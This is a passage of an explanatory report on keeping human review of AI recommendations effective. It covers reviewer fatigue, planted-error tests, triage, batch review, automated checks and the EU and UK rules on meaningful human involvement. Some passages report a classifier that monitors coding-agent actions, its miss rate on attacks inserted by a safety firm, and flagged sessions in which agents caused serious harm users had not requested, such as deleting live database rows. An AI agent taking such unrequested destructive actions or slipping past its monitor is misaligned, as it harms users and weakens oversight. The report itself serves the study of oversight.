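A narrower stop can avoid this. If the fault affects only flood claims, and these make up a tenth of the queue, two or three handlers can decide all of them unaided while the others keep up with the rest. For this to work, the software must be able to stop recommendations for one type of claim while continuing them for the others, and enough handlers must still know how to decide a flood claim without a recommendation. The drill should run long enough for some of them to try deciding claims this way.

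## Changing the work when review has weakened

When reviewers miss planted errors, Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the organisation respond with a break, a rotation to other tasks or retraining. All three are remedies for a problem with the reviewer. But the test item may have been unfair, the queue too long, or the screen missing the one document that mattered. Some approval steps may also not be worth keeping. It helps to find the cause before changing anything, because a break won't fix the problem if the reviewer wasn't shown the necessary document.

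Suppose the claims office's reviewers catch only 10% of the planted errors in flood claims. The head of claims could ask these questions, starting with the cheapest to answer:

| Question | Evidence for "yes" | Change to make |
|---|---|---|
| Was the item unfair? | Senior handlers who see the claim without the AI's recommendation also get it wrong | Repair or drop the item and correct the score |
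| Was the reviewer overloaded? | Reviewers catch similar errors when they have more time | Fewer approvals, or more time for each |
| Was the information inadequate? | Reviewers catch similar errors once they have the full file in front of them | Put the missing evidence on the screen |
| Is the skill missing? | Reviewers still miss the errors with the full file and plenty of time | Training, unaided practice, or a specialist for those claims |
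| Is the approval step pointless? | Capable reviewers stop almost nothing that software would let through, or can't change the result | Software checks and random review |

A short retest can separate overload, poor information and missing skill. The office gives each reviewer five new flood claims with errors under ordinary conditions, five more with unlimited time, and another five with unlimited time and the full policy open beside the recommendation. If the team catches 12%, 20% and 70% of the errors in those three rounds, the main problem is that the screen shows too little information. If it catches 12%, 20% and 25%, the reviewers probably don't understand flood exclusions. The retest needs its own round under ordinary conditions because people try harder when they know they're being tested. With 50 claims in each round, the margin of error is up to 14 points, so only large differences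 are reliable.

### Sending fewer decisions to the reviewer

It may seem odd that fewer approvals could make a system safer, since every case the reviewer doesn't see goes through without a human check. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simple model to show how this could happen. Software gives each action proposed by a coding agent a risk score. Actions with low scores go ahead, and the rest go to a person. The person's reliability, meaning the chance of stopping a dangerous action, depends on ℓ, the number of reviews so far:

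r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

Reliability is 1 up to a capacity of C reviews. It then falls by 0.02 with each further review until it reaches a floor of 0.2. If C is 25, the reviewer stops every dangerous action among the first 25, has a 60% chance of stopping one at the 45th review, and a 20% chance from the 65th onwards.

Turan ran the model on 125 actions. With a capacity of 25, having the person review only the riskiest 64% of actions instead of all of them cut the share of dangerous actions that got through from 57% to 42%. With a capacity of 50, the best result came from reviewing 72%, which cut that share from 39% to 22%.

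This is a simulation, and nobody has fitted its fatigue curve to real people. The result depends entirely on that curve, because if reliability stayed constant, sending more actions to the person could never let more danger through. Turan acknowledges this, and also that real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh. Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session. The English mammogram readers detected cancer as well after 200 cases as at the start. The 125 actions were deliberately difficult, and one person labelled them all.

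The model is still useful for working out how good a sorting rule has to be. Suppose each claims reviewer starts every morning fresh, with a capacity of 25. The formula gives an average reliability of 56% over 100 recommendations and 94% over 40. If software picks 40 recommendations that contain 80% of the errors, the reviewer stops 75% of all errors, up from 56%. If the 40 contain only half of the errors, the reviewer stops 47%, which is worse than reviewing all 100. To break even, the sort has to put at least 59% of the errors into the reviewer's 40.

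### Sorting by stakes and reversibility

An organisation can sort decisions by how much harm an error would do and whether anyone could undo it. Simply counting errors gives an overpaid window repair the same weight as a wrongly denied operation. Mitchell and colleagues recommend specifying in advance what an AI agent may do without approval, so that people focus on decisions that need judgement.

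Suppose the 40 high-stakes recommendations contain only half of the errors, but each of those errors costs $2,000, while an error in the other 60 costs $50. Under Turan's curve, a reviewer who checks all 100 lets through errors that cost an average of $455 a day. A reviewer who checks only the 40 lets through more errors, but they cost an average of $85 a day. The result depends on how much the reviewer's checking improves when the queue gets shorter, so the office should repeat the calculation with its own catch rates.

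The office can make some decisions easier to reverse. If it holds denial letters until the next morning, a reviewer who has second thoughts can still stop one. It can't delay an emergency payment to a family whose house has flooded, so a person should review that case straight away.

Sorting creates a new risk, because a dangerous case that is sorted wrongly skips the reviewer. The office should therefore sort by facts it can check independently, such as the sum claimed, and not by the AI's confidence. It should also keep the exempt claims in the pool for random review. If 60% of the queue were exempt, that pool would include 120,000 claims a year that no person had seen.

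### Approving plans and batches

Another way to reduce the number of approvals is to make each one cover more. Claude Code's users reject far more plans than individual commands, so a plan may be easier to engage with. But a good plan doesn't guarantee good work. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. A person or software has to check that the agent follows the plan.

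People can also accept a plan without thinking about it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested cognitive forcing functions, features meant to prevent this by making people think before they can proceed. In the experiment, 214 people completed writing tasks with an AI that produced a plan and a draft. Before judging the draft, some had to answer short questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, what would happen if a key step changed, or both. A control group answered no questions.

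The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to the mental effort participants reported. Asking both kinds of question did not work better and may have done harm. Participants found the what-if questions more helpful, so an office that chose questions by reviewers' preferences might choose the wrong ones. The experiment doesn't show whether questions about assumptions still work after someone has answered them a hundred times.

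For work that doesn't come with a plan, Mitchell and colleagues suggest batch review, in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work and the reviewer sees all the changes together. The claims office could show 20 flood recommendations from the same storm side by side. A reviewer might then notice that 14 of them rely on the same exclusion, which nobody would see when reviewing one claim at a time. At a 1% error rate, about 18% of such batches contain at least one error, so reviewers have a reason to object much more often than they do on single screens.

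One careless click now approves 20 claims, and a reviewer has to read all 20 files to find a mistake that affects only one of them. Batches therefore suit faults with a common cause and decisions that can safely wait. Mitchell and colleagues propose the method but don't test it, so the office should plant errors in some of its first batches and check whether reviewers catch them as often as they do in single claims.

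### Handing routine checks to software

Some checks need no judgement, and ordinary software can do them as accurately at the end of the day as at the start. It can confirm that a policy was in force on the date of the loss, that the payment is below the policy limit and that the AI has subtracted the excess. In the office's first escalation drill, a simple arithmetic check would have caught the staged fault before any reviewer saw it.

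Decisions that do call for some judgement are harder to hand over. Anthropic handed over decisions of this kind when it let a classifier approve most of Claude Code's actions. The classifier easily beat the 1,053 paid testers, but the testers weren't working on their own projects, so Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity of seven out of ten meant something like deleting rows from a company's live database.

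Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These percentages cover only the sessions that the safety systems flagged. If the systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of classifier sessions, serious unrequested harm would occur in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all classifier sessions, making the manual sessions slightly safer. Anthropic doesn't publish the share of sessions it flagged. Users also chose their own mode, so those who switched to the classifier may have had different habits or given the agent different work. All of them had agreed to let Anthropic use their data, and the grader was a model that could be wrong. The comparison supports the tester experiment, but it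 can't show that the classifier caused the lower rate.

Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to insert artificial attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. The attacks were more malicious than anything the agent would normally do, so the miss rate for ordinary work may be quite different.

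An organisation could copy two features of the design. The classifier never approves certain actions, such as sending secret data outside the company, so a user who wants to take one has to leave the automatic mode or run the command personally. The system also goes back to asking the user if the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session. People then see the unusual sessions and few of the routine ones.

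### When the person is worth keeping

Reviewers sometimes make decisions worse. *Putting a human in the loop* reports an experiment in which people were more willing to use an algorithm's estimates if they could adjust them, but the adjustments reduced accuracy. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes a proposal to test AI systems before approval with minimal clinician oversight, and then to rely on spot checks and random audits.

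The claims office can estimate what its approval step adds. Suppose software checks stop 1,800 of the AI's 2,000 errors a year and ten reviewers catch 10% of the remaining 200. The reviewers then prevent 20 errors a year, and their needless overrides may well do more harm than those errors would have. If most of the 20 are wrongful denials of sick people's claims, it would make more sense to have two reviewers handle only those claims than to have ten handle everything.

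There are good reasons not to remove the human reviewer altogether. A reviewer may know something that isn't in the file, for instance because the claimant called that morning. An AI model that checks another AI model may share its blind spots. Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions when they involve high-stakes changes to live systems.

Reviewers also give the office its quickest warning of a new fault. If the AI suddenly gets one recommendation in five wrong, a team with a 50% catch rate overrides 12 or 13 of these errors in an hour. A random review of ten cases a day would find about two errors a day. An office that removes its reviewers would need a much larger random sample, or automatic alarms, to detect the fault as quickly.

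The office can first stop requiring approvals for one low-stakes type of claim. If errors found by random review don't rise over several months, it can extend the change to other types.

### Breaks and rotation

Breaks are the most familiar remedy for tired reviewers, and they make people feel better. *Take a break* describes an experiment in which radiologists read three-dimensional mammograms for two hours. Those who had a break reported less fatigue, and measurements of their blinking also indicated less fatigue, but their accuracy wasn't significantly different. CASRA's one-hour baggage experiment had a similar result, and even the difference in stress was small, with ratings of 1.7 on a five-point scale without breaks and 1.4 with them.

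The timing of breaks may not matter much either. Buser and colleagues cite an experiment in which novices inspected X-ray images for an hour and performed equally well with ten-minute breaks, five-minute breaks or breaks whenever they liked. In their own four-month airport study, differences between screeners explained 5.5 times as much of the variation in catching threats as session length, workload, time of day and date combined. Assigning the work to people who are good at it may therefore help more than changing the schedule, provided the office has enough test results to identify them.

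Compulsory breaks can even do harm, because the English mammogram readers recalled more women just after one. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues calculate that in a programme screening two million women a year, the difference in recall rate between the start of a session and after 200 cases amounts to 28,400 unnecessary recalls. They recommend letting experts work without interruption for as long as they choose. But in an office where reviewers have become too reluctant to object, a break that makes them more willing to do so might help.

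If the claims office's hourly catch rates fall during the day, a break after lunch or a shorter stint is worth trying. If the rates don't fall, breaks may still be worth having for the staff's sake.

Rotating reviewers to a different kind of work can do more than rest them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest alternating between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task, which would also keep skills in use. They cite no test of whether this raises the catch rate.

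### Required reasons and better information

Asking reviewers to write a reason makes them do more than click, but the wording of the question matters. "Why do you approve?" is likely to get a stock answer such as "consistent with policy". Ghosh and colleagues cite earlier work by Buçinca and colleagues in which people who had to consider why the AI's suggestion might be wrong relied less on bad suggestions than people who only saw explanations, but they also found the more effective designs frustrating. The claims office could ask, "Which fact would change this decision if it were wrong?" on a random share of claims, because a reviewer who can't name one probably hasn't read the file.

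If the retest shows that reviewers lack information, a longer explanation from the AI may not help. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. A paragraph on why the AI denied a flood claim can sound convincing, but the reviewer may still have to search a 40-page policy to check it. Showing the relevant clause next to the photograph and the date of the loss lets the reviewer check the denial in seconds.

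The screen also needs to show the evidence against the recommendation. If it displays only the clause the AI relied on, the reviewer won't see an exception two pages later. The office can test this by planting errors that can be detected only from passages the AI didn't select.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

If reviewers agree too readily with an answer they have seen, the obvious remedy is to hide it until they have formed their own. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 150 people in Spain who judged whether defendants in three criminal cases were guilty. Each case came with seven witness statements that pointed the same way. A supposed AI system gave the right assessment in the first two cases and the wrong one in the third. People who judged the third case before seeing the wrong assessment were more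 accurate than those who saw it first.

That comparison somewhat favours deciding first, because nobody can be swayed by advice they haven't seen yet. An office needs to know whether people keep to a correct answer once the AI contradicts it. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues that comes closer to testing this. Participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. When the AI was wrong, those who had answered first followed it less often and did better, but they still sometimes followed it. In an experiment by Green and Chen, people estimated whether defendants would miss a court date or be arrested before trial. They were most accurate when they made one estimate before seeing the algorithm's and another afterwards.

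A trial with doctors had a different result. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 people to classify recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The study calls them physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. The participants heard 40 recordings in four blocks of ten, and the AI's accuracy fell from 90% in the first block to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before giving their own. The other half answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could change theirs.

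Deciding before seeing the AI's answer made no difference overall. In the last block, participants who decided first got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With 24 people in each group, the margin of error on that gap is about 14 points, so deciding first may not have lowered accuracy, but there is no sign that it helped.

The doctors' first answers about whether a heart was normal were about as accurate in the last block as in the first, but they gave up correct answers when the AI disagreed. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the doctors doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. Their confidence in their first answers fell sooner than their trust in the system, which the researchers had introduced as 96% accurate. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the AI had got worse, and only 18 said so when asked directly about changes.

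A real AI system would rarely fall to 0% accuracy within 40 cases. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, which may have confused people. But *AI Watchdog* cites another failure. In a study of 373 people who judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent, three forcing functions failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking.

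Deciding first may work best when people can be sure of their own answer. Seven witness statements that agree are clearer evidence than a faint heart murmur. The studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this, but a process that doesn't rely on the reviewer's confidence seems safer. The claims office could record the reviewer's first answer, lock it, and send every disagreement with the AI to a senior handler. In the heart-sound trial, this would have preserved the correct answers that participants abandoned.

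The main drawback is the time this takes. A handler needs about 12 minutes to decide a claim without the AI, so doing this for all 200,000 claims would take 40,000 hours a year and defeat the purpose of having an AI. Doing it only for the 2% with the highest stakes would take 800 hours a year, or about half of one full-time job.

The heart-sound trial also gives evidence both for and against keeping a human reviewer. When the AI was right 90% of the time, participants lowered accuracy to 81%. When the AI was always wrong, their final answers were still right 58% of the time.

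### Warnings that the AI can be wrong

Many AI products carry a warning that the AI can make mistakes, perhaps because one is so easy to add. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested warnings in three experiments. Participants sorted pictures of invented tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common, with an AI's recommendation above each picture. Ten of the AI's 60 recommendations were wrong, always for the same mixture of cells. Participants then continued the task without the AI.

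The first experiment involved three groups, with 175 students in total. At the start, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and the third read neither. When the AI was wrong, the groups made errors 13%, 20% and 29% of the time, respectively. The difference between the first and third groups became statistically clear only in the second half of the AI-assisted work, as students without a warning increasingly followed the AI.

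In the second experiment, with 198 people recruited online, a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes reduced these errors from about 30% to 17%. The third experiment repeated the second with 243 people and added a group that always worked without the AI. This time the warning made little difference while the AI was on. People made errors on 32% of the critical samples with the warning and 35% without it, while the group that worked without the AI made errors on only 4%.

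Most people in the third experiment noticed that the AI made mistakes, and their average estimates of its error rate were close to correct, but they still followed many of its wrong recommendations. In the heart-sound trial, by contrast, most of the doctors didn't notice the problem. A warning mainly tells people that errors exist, which may not help someone who already knows this but can't tell whether the AI is wrong about the case on the screen.

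Participants in these experiments also read the warning only once, about 15 minutes before they finished. Each claims reviewer would see a permanent banner 20,000 times a year, and the security research suggests that people would soon stop noticing it. If the office uses a warning, it could choose a specific one that changes, such as "Last week the AI misread two flood exclusions. Check clause 14." The warning should also mention errors instead of accuracy. "About one of your 100 recommendations today will be wrong" contains the same information as "99% accurate" but gives the reviewer something to look for.

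### Unaided practice

If reviewers miss errors even with plenty of time and the full file, they need to learn or relearn the work. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers regularly do the task without AI. Vicente and Matute's experiments suggest that practice alone isn't enough. In the third experiment, people who had used the AI without a warning still made errors on 24% of the critical samples after it was switched off, compared with 6% for people who had never used it. The first group had apparently learned the AI's mistake. The warning did seem to help here, since the group that received it made errors on 15%.

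Claims handlers who practise alone may likewise repeat what the AI taught them, so they need someone to check the results. The office could give each handler two past claims a week with the AI's recommendation removed, then check their decisions against answers that senior staff have agreed on. At 12 minutes per claim, this takes each handler 16 hours a year. A handler who decides most of the flood practice claims correctly, but approves wrong flood recommendations in the queue, has the skill and isn't using it, so more training would waste their time.

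None of these studies tested whether months of unaided practice help people catch more AI errors. The reasons for such practice are the general finding that people lose skills they don't use, and the need for somebody to do the work when the AI is off.

### Changed incentives

Reviewers may check badly because their employer rewards them for it. A reviewer with a target of 100 approvals a day doesn't have time for the four-minute checks described earlier once meetings, calls and difficult claims have taken an hour or two. Mitchell and colleagues advise organisations to drop targets that discourage scrutiny and to reward good oversight. They also advise against giving approval work to anyone who benefits from the output being approved. In the claims office, a manager whose bonus depends on low payouts shouldn't approve denials.

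There is little direct evidence on incentives. The small bonus for accuracy in the greenhouse-gas experiment had no clear effect, and the case for paying people to catch planted errors comes from a mathematical model. Rewards could also make reviewers object to everything unless needless overrides count against them. Removing a harmful target seems a safer start than adding a bonus, because it costs little and creates no new number for people to manipulate.

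The information people receive can also change their incentives. Agudo and colleagues describe RisCanvi, a system that estimates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials disagree with it 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. The system doesn't show officials the 18% figure. An official who wrongly overrules the system has to explain why, while one who agrees with it can cite its estimate. Showing officials the figure would at least give them a defensible reason to disagree.

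### Testing the change

The claims office can try a remedy on five of its ten reviewers before adopting it for everyone, while still planting errors for all ten. Each group then sees about five planted errors a day. If the remedy raises the catch rate from 10% to 30%, the office needs about 59 planted errors in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which takes 12 working days. Detecting a rise from 10% to 20% with the same probability takes about 40 working days.

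With only five people in a group, one unusually good reviewer can distort the result. The office should compare each group's catch rate with its own earlier rate and with the other group's, and swap the groups after a few months. It should also count false alarms and minutes per claim, since a question that raises the catch rate may also add to the backlog.

The trial needs to run long enough for reviewers to get used to the redesigned screen, because a prompt that merely looks different can restore attention for a while. If the catch rate jumps in the first fortnight and is back at 10% by the third month, the reviewers were responding to the novelty, and the office still has too many approvals.

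## What regulators count as real human review

If the claims office stops requiring approvals for one type of claim, or lets reviewers skim those claims, the legal status of the decisions may change. European and UK data protection law gives people extra rights when a machine alone makes an important decision about them, and a decision can still count as the machine's alone after an employee clicks to approve it. The EU's AI Act will also require human oversight of many AI systems. These rules cover reviewers' training and authority in some detail, but none sets a minimum catch rate or expressly requires anyone to measure the rate.

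### When an approved decision still counts as automated

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that significantly affect a person and are "based solely on automated processing". As Rijo explains in *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026), an organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

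Under 2017 guidelines from European data protection authorities, an organisation cannot avoid the rules on automated decisions by having an employee click "approve". Human involvement must be meaningful and "not a token review". In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA. It held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, read the judgment as depending on how decisive the automated step was, even if the person who made the final decision could have decided otherwise.

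On that reading, review fatigue could make a compliant organisation non-compliant. A claims office might start with reviewers who read every file and, two years later, have reviewers who approve each one in five seconds. Its written procedures would be the same, but its decisions would depend almost entirely on the AI.

The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in 2026 over automated decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022. According to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently deactivated some with persistently low ratings. The fine also covered Uber's failure to tell drivers enough about this. Uber has appealed and, according to a news story carried by Euronext, claims it never automated permanent deactivations.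 Part of the dispute is about whether a person took part in decisions made years ago. A dated record of who reviewed each case and what they looked at would help settle that, but a policy promising human review would not.

### The UK's draft criteria

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. UK organisations may now make significant decisions without human review if they tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene. The limits are tighter for sensitive data such as health information. A claims office that wanted its AI to settle injury claims alone would need each claimant's explicit consent, or a substantial public interest ground combined with a contract or a law.

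The new UK law defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the UK's data protection regulator, proposed criteria for what counts as meaningful in draft guidance. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point when they can still affect the outcome
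- be able to influence the outcome, with the discretion and authority to change it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the relevant data behind the decision.

The reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision, before it takes effect, and the organisation should keep a record of how the reviewer took part. Designing the system doesn't count as human review, and spot checks aren't enough because nobody considers the decisions outside the sample.

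Regulators' standards for human review affect some of the changes that would otherwise help with review fatigue. If the claims office exempted 60% of its queue from review and rechecked a random sample, 120,000 decisions a year would become solely automated. The ICO lists denial of insurance among the effects that can make a decision significant, so the office would probably have to offer the safeguards on at least the denials, even if the AI was rarely wrong. A reviewer who approved 20 flood claims in one batch would have to consider the facts of each. Simple arithmetic checks are less of a problem, because a system that only applies a rule that a person set isn't making a decision of its own.

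The criteria are not final. Inside Privacy reports that the ICO published its draft guidance on automated decisions on 31 March 2026 and accepted comments until 29 May. The ICO's *Technology* page lists the final version for "Winter 2026". A new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's functions on 30 September (DCMS, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026). On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the guidance as forthcoming.

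The regulator also plans a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which it would take into account when enforcing the law. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, reports that the regulator asked for evidence on AI agents to help prepare the code.

The draft asks for a record of the reviewer's involvement, but not for evidence that the reviewer catches errors. The ICO took a similar approach in 2019. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), it wanted organisations' monitoring reports to flag reviewers who routinely agreed with the AI and couldn't show that they had genuinely assessed its outputs. The second condition is essential because frequent agreement alone doesn't show careless review. The claims office would need other evidence, such as which documents the reviewer opened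 or how many planted errors they caught.

### Employers who thought they had human review

On the same day as the draft guidance, the ICO published findings from its work with more than 30 employers, who took part voluntarily between March 2025 and January 2026. Many used tools that score how well job applicants suit a role. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most employers regarded these tools as decision support, because hiring managers looked at the scores and chose who went forward. The evidence indicated that in practice the employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

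In one case study, a tool rated candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review every candidate, but concentrated on the green ones and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those red rejections as solely automated, even though a person made them. The same manager's decisions can therefore count as human for some candidates and solely automated for others.

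An average would hide this. If a manager spends two minutes on each of 100 green applications and three seconds on each of 900 red ones, the average is about 15 seconds, which describes neither group. An employer needs to report reading times separately for each score band, and the claims office should do the same for recommended payments and denials.

The findings are better evidence of how review can fail in recruitment than of how often it fails. The employers volunteered, so they may not be typical, and the ICO doesn't say exactly how many fell short or how many rejected candidates deserved to go further. It does cite a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 UK recruitment and personnel professionals said they automated rejections entirely.

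The findings also cast doubt on more reassuring surveys. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites government research in which 84% of organisations that use AI said they checked its outputs, and 67% reported significant checking. In another survey, only 1% of UK businesses that handle digital personal data reported automated decision-making. The ICO suggests the figure is low because many systems keep some human involvement. But if most of the employers it spoke to had misclassified their tools, other businesses may have done so too.

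The ICO expects employers either to review every candidate properly or to accept that some decisions are automated and provide the safeguards. For an employer with thousands of applicants, the second option may protect candidates better. A rejected candidate who can easily get a person to reconsider is probably better off than one whose application a tired manager glanced at, but only if candidates know about this right and use it.

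### What the AI Act will require

The AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between providers, who develop AI systems, and deployers, who use them. These oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including many used in education, credit scoring and public services. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and must enable those people to "remain aware" of automation bias. Under Article 26(2), deployers must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training, and authority, as well as the necessary support".

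These duties don't apply yet, because an amending regulation postponed them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* says the regulation was published on 24 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, and says lawmakers wanted companies to have technical standards before the duties began.

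The duties may not apply at all if a provider decides for itself that a system on the Annex III list poses no significant risk, for example because it isn't meant to influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review". Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may over-rely on such a system anyway. The Act sets no standard for this human review, and no authority checks the provider's assessment before the system goes on sale.

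Complying with the AI Act doesn't guarantee compliance with the GDPR. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a decision can still be solely automated under Article 22 of the GDPR even when the provider and deployer have met their oversight duties under the AI Act and the reviewer knows about automation bias. A trained reviewer who approves whatever the system recommends doesn't make the decision human.

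### Advice that isn't binding

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, published *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* in September 2025. The document is non-binding and offers no legal interpretation. It calls oversight effective only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm. That is a more demanding aim than recording that a person took part.

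The EDPS says that people can deal with unexpected situations only if they have enough time to react and a screen that helps them intervene. It suggests teaching reviewers the strengths and limitations of their AI tools. It also recommends showing them confidence scores and the reasons for a decision, though research on explanations suggests that reasons help mainly when they make the answer easier to check.

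Formal authority to overrule a system may not be enough, because reviewers may fear the consequences if the system later proves right. Some overseers lack even that authority. In 2020, England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator used the algorithm.

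The EDPS advises organisations to treat a system as if it were autonomous when reviewers rely heavily on its recommendations. For the claims office, this would mean assuming that the AI's errors reach claimants until there is evidence that reviewers stop them.

Outside Europe, NIST's voluntary Playbook recommends some continuing evidence of oversight, including statistics on overrides. In California, businesses must comply with binding rules on automated decision-making technology from 1 January 2027.

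### Awareness without measurement

The AI Act appears to be the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, and Laux and Ruschemeier criticize how it does so. Article 14 requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias, but it doesn't expressly require anyone to check whether reviewers then rely on the AI less. A provider might put a paragraph about the bias in the manual and consider that enough. Vicente and Matute's third experiment suggests that awareness alone may achieve little.

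Article 14 also places the duty only on the provider, who controls the screen and the instructions. Workload, targets and staffing, which the deployer controls, can cause automation bias too. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the deployer's duty to assign competent, well-supported reviewers should include making them aware of the bias.

They also point out that Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and they think that requirement makes little sense if nobody checks whether the awareness measures work. If courts agree, the Act already requires some measurement. But these duties don't apply until late 2027, and nobody can be sure how courts will read them.

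It will be hard to prove that automation bias caused a particular failure. One wrong approval is weak evidence, because careful reviewers miss errors too. Recreating the conditions in an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who could examine the time stamps on decisions for signs of inattention.

A year of planted-error results would be far better evidence, but an organisation might prefer not to have it. If the claims office finds that its reviewers catch 10% of planted errors, a claimant's lawyer could use that figure against it, while an office that never measured would have no such figure to disclose. A legal duty to measure would remove the advantage of not measuring.

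The main reply to this criticism is that fixed tests would suit some sectors badly. Much of the support for this reply comes from Laux and Ruschemeier, who warn that measures set in advance for every use would miss important differences in context. Some decisions also have no agreed right answer. Suppose the provider of a hiring tool considers the tool fair if women's selection rate is at least 80% of men's. An employer using it interviews three of ten women and four of ten men. The ratio is 75%, which fails the provider's standard, but the employer may still judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on statistical thresholds. In a court case, only another legal procedure can decide whether the result was correct.

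Fixed tests could also be impractical for small organisations. An employer that receives 200 applications a year would have to plant 100 false ones to test a single reviewer 100 times.

These are good reasons not to impose one test and pass mark on every sector, but weaker objections to a general duty to measure. Without knowing who the best candidate is, an employer can learn how much a score influences its managers by giving two groups the same applications with different scores. The claims office's planted errors would take about 67 hours a year, which is little time for a team of ten.

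Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing every oversight arrangement could be the "gold standard", but doubt that lawmakers would require anything so costly. As a compromise, they propose that the technical standards for the Act refer to current research on how people work with AI, perhaps through a checklist that psychologists have verified.

### Records for each rule

None of these rules prescribes the exact records below, but each record would help an organisation to show that its review is real.

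| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Useful records |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | In force | For each case, who reviewed it, what they saw and opened, how long they took, and what they decided and why |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Law in force, guidance in draft | The same, with proof that review came before the decision took effect; for automated decisions, notices to people, their challenges and the results |
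| AI Act, Article 14 (providers) | Applies from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses | Instructions on automation bias, and tests of whether the screen and warnings reduce missed errors |
| AI Act, Article 26(2) (deployers) | As for Article 14 | Reviewers' training, written authority to override, workload and planted-error results |
| EDPS advice | Non-binding | Time available per case, what happened to reviewers who overrode the system, and errors stopped |
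| NIST Playbook | Voluntary | Audit logs, and statistics on overrides, complaints and response times |
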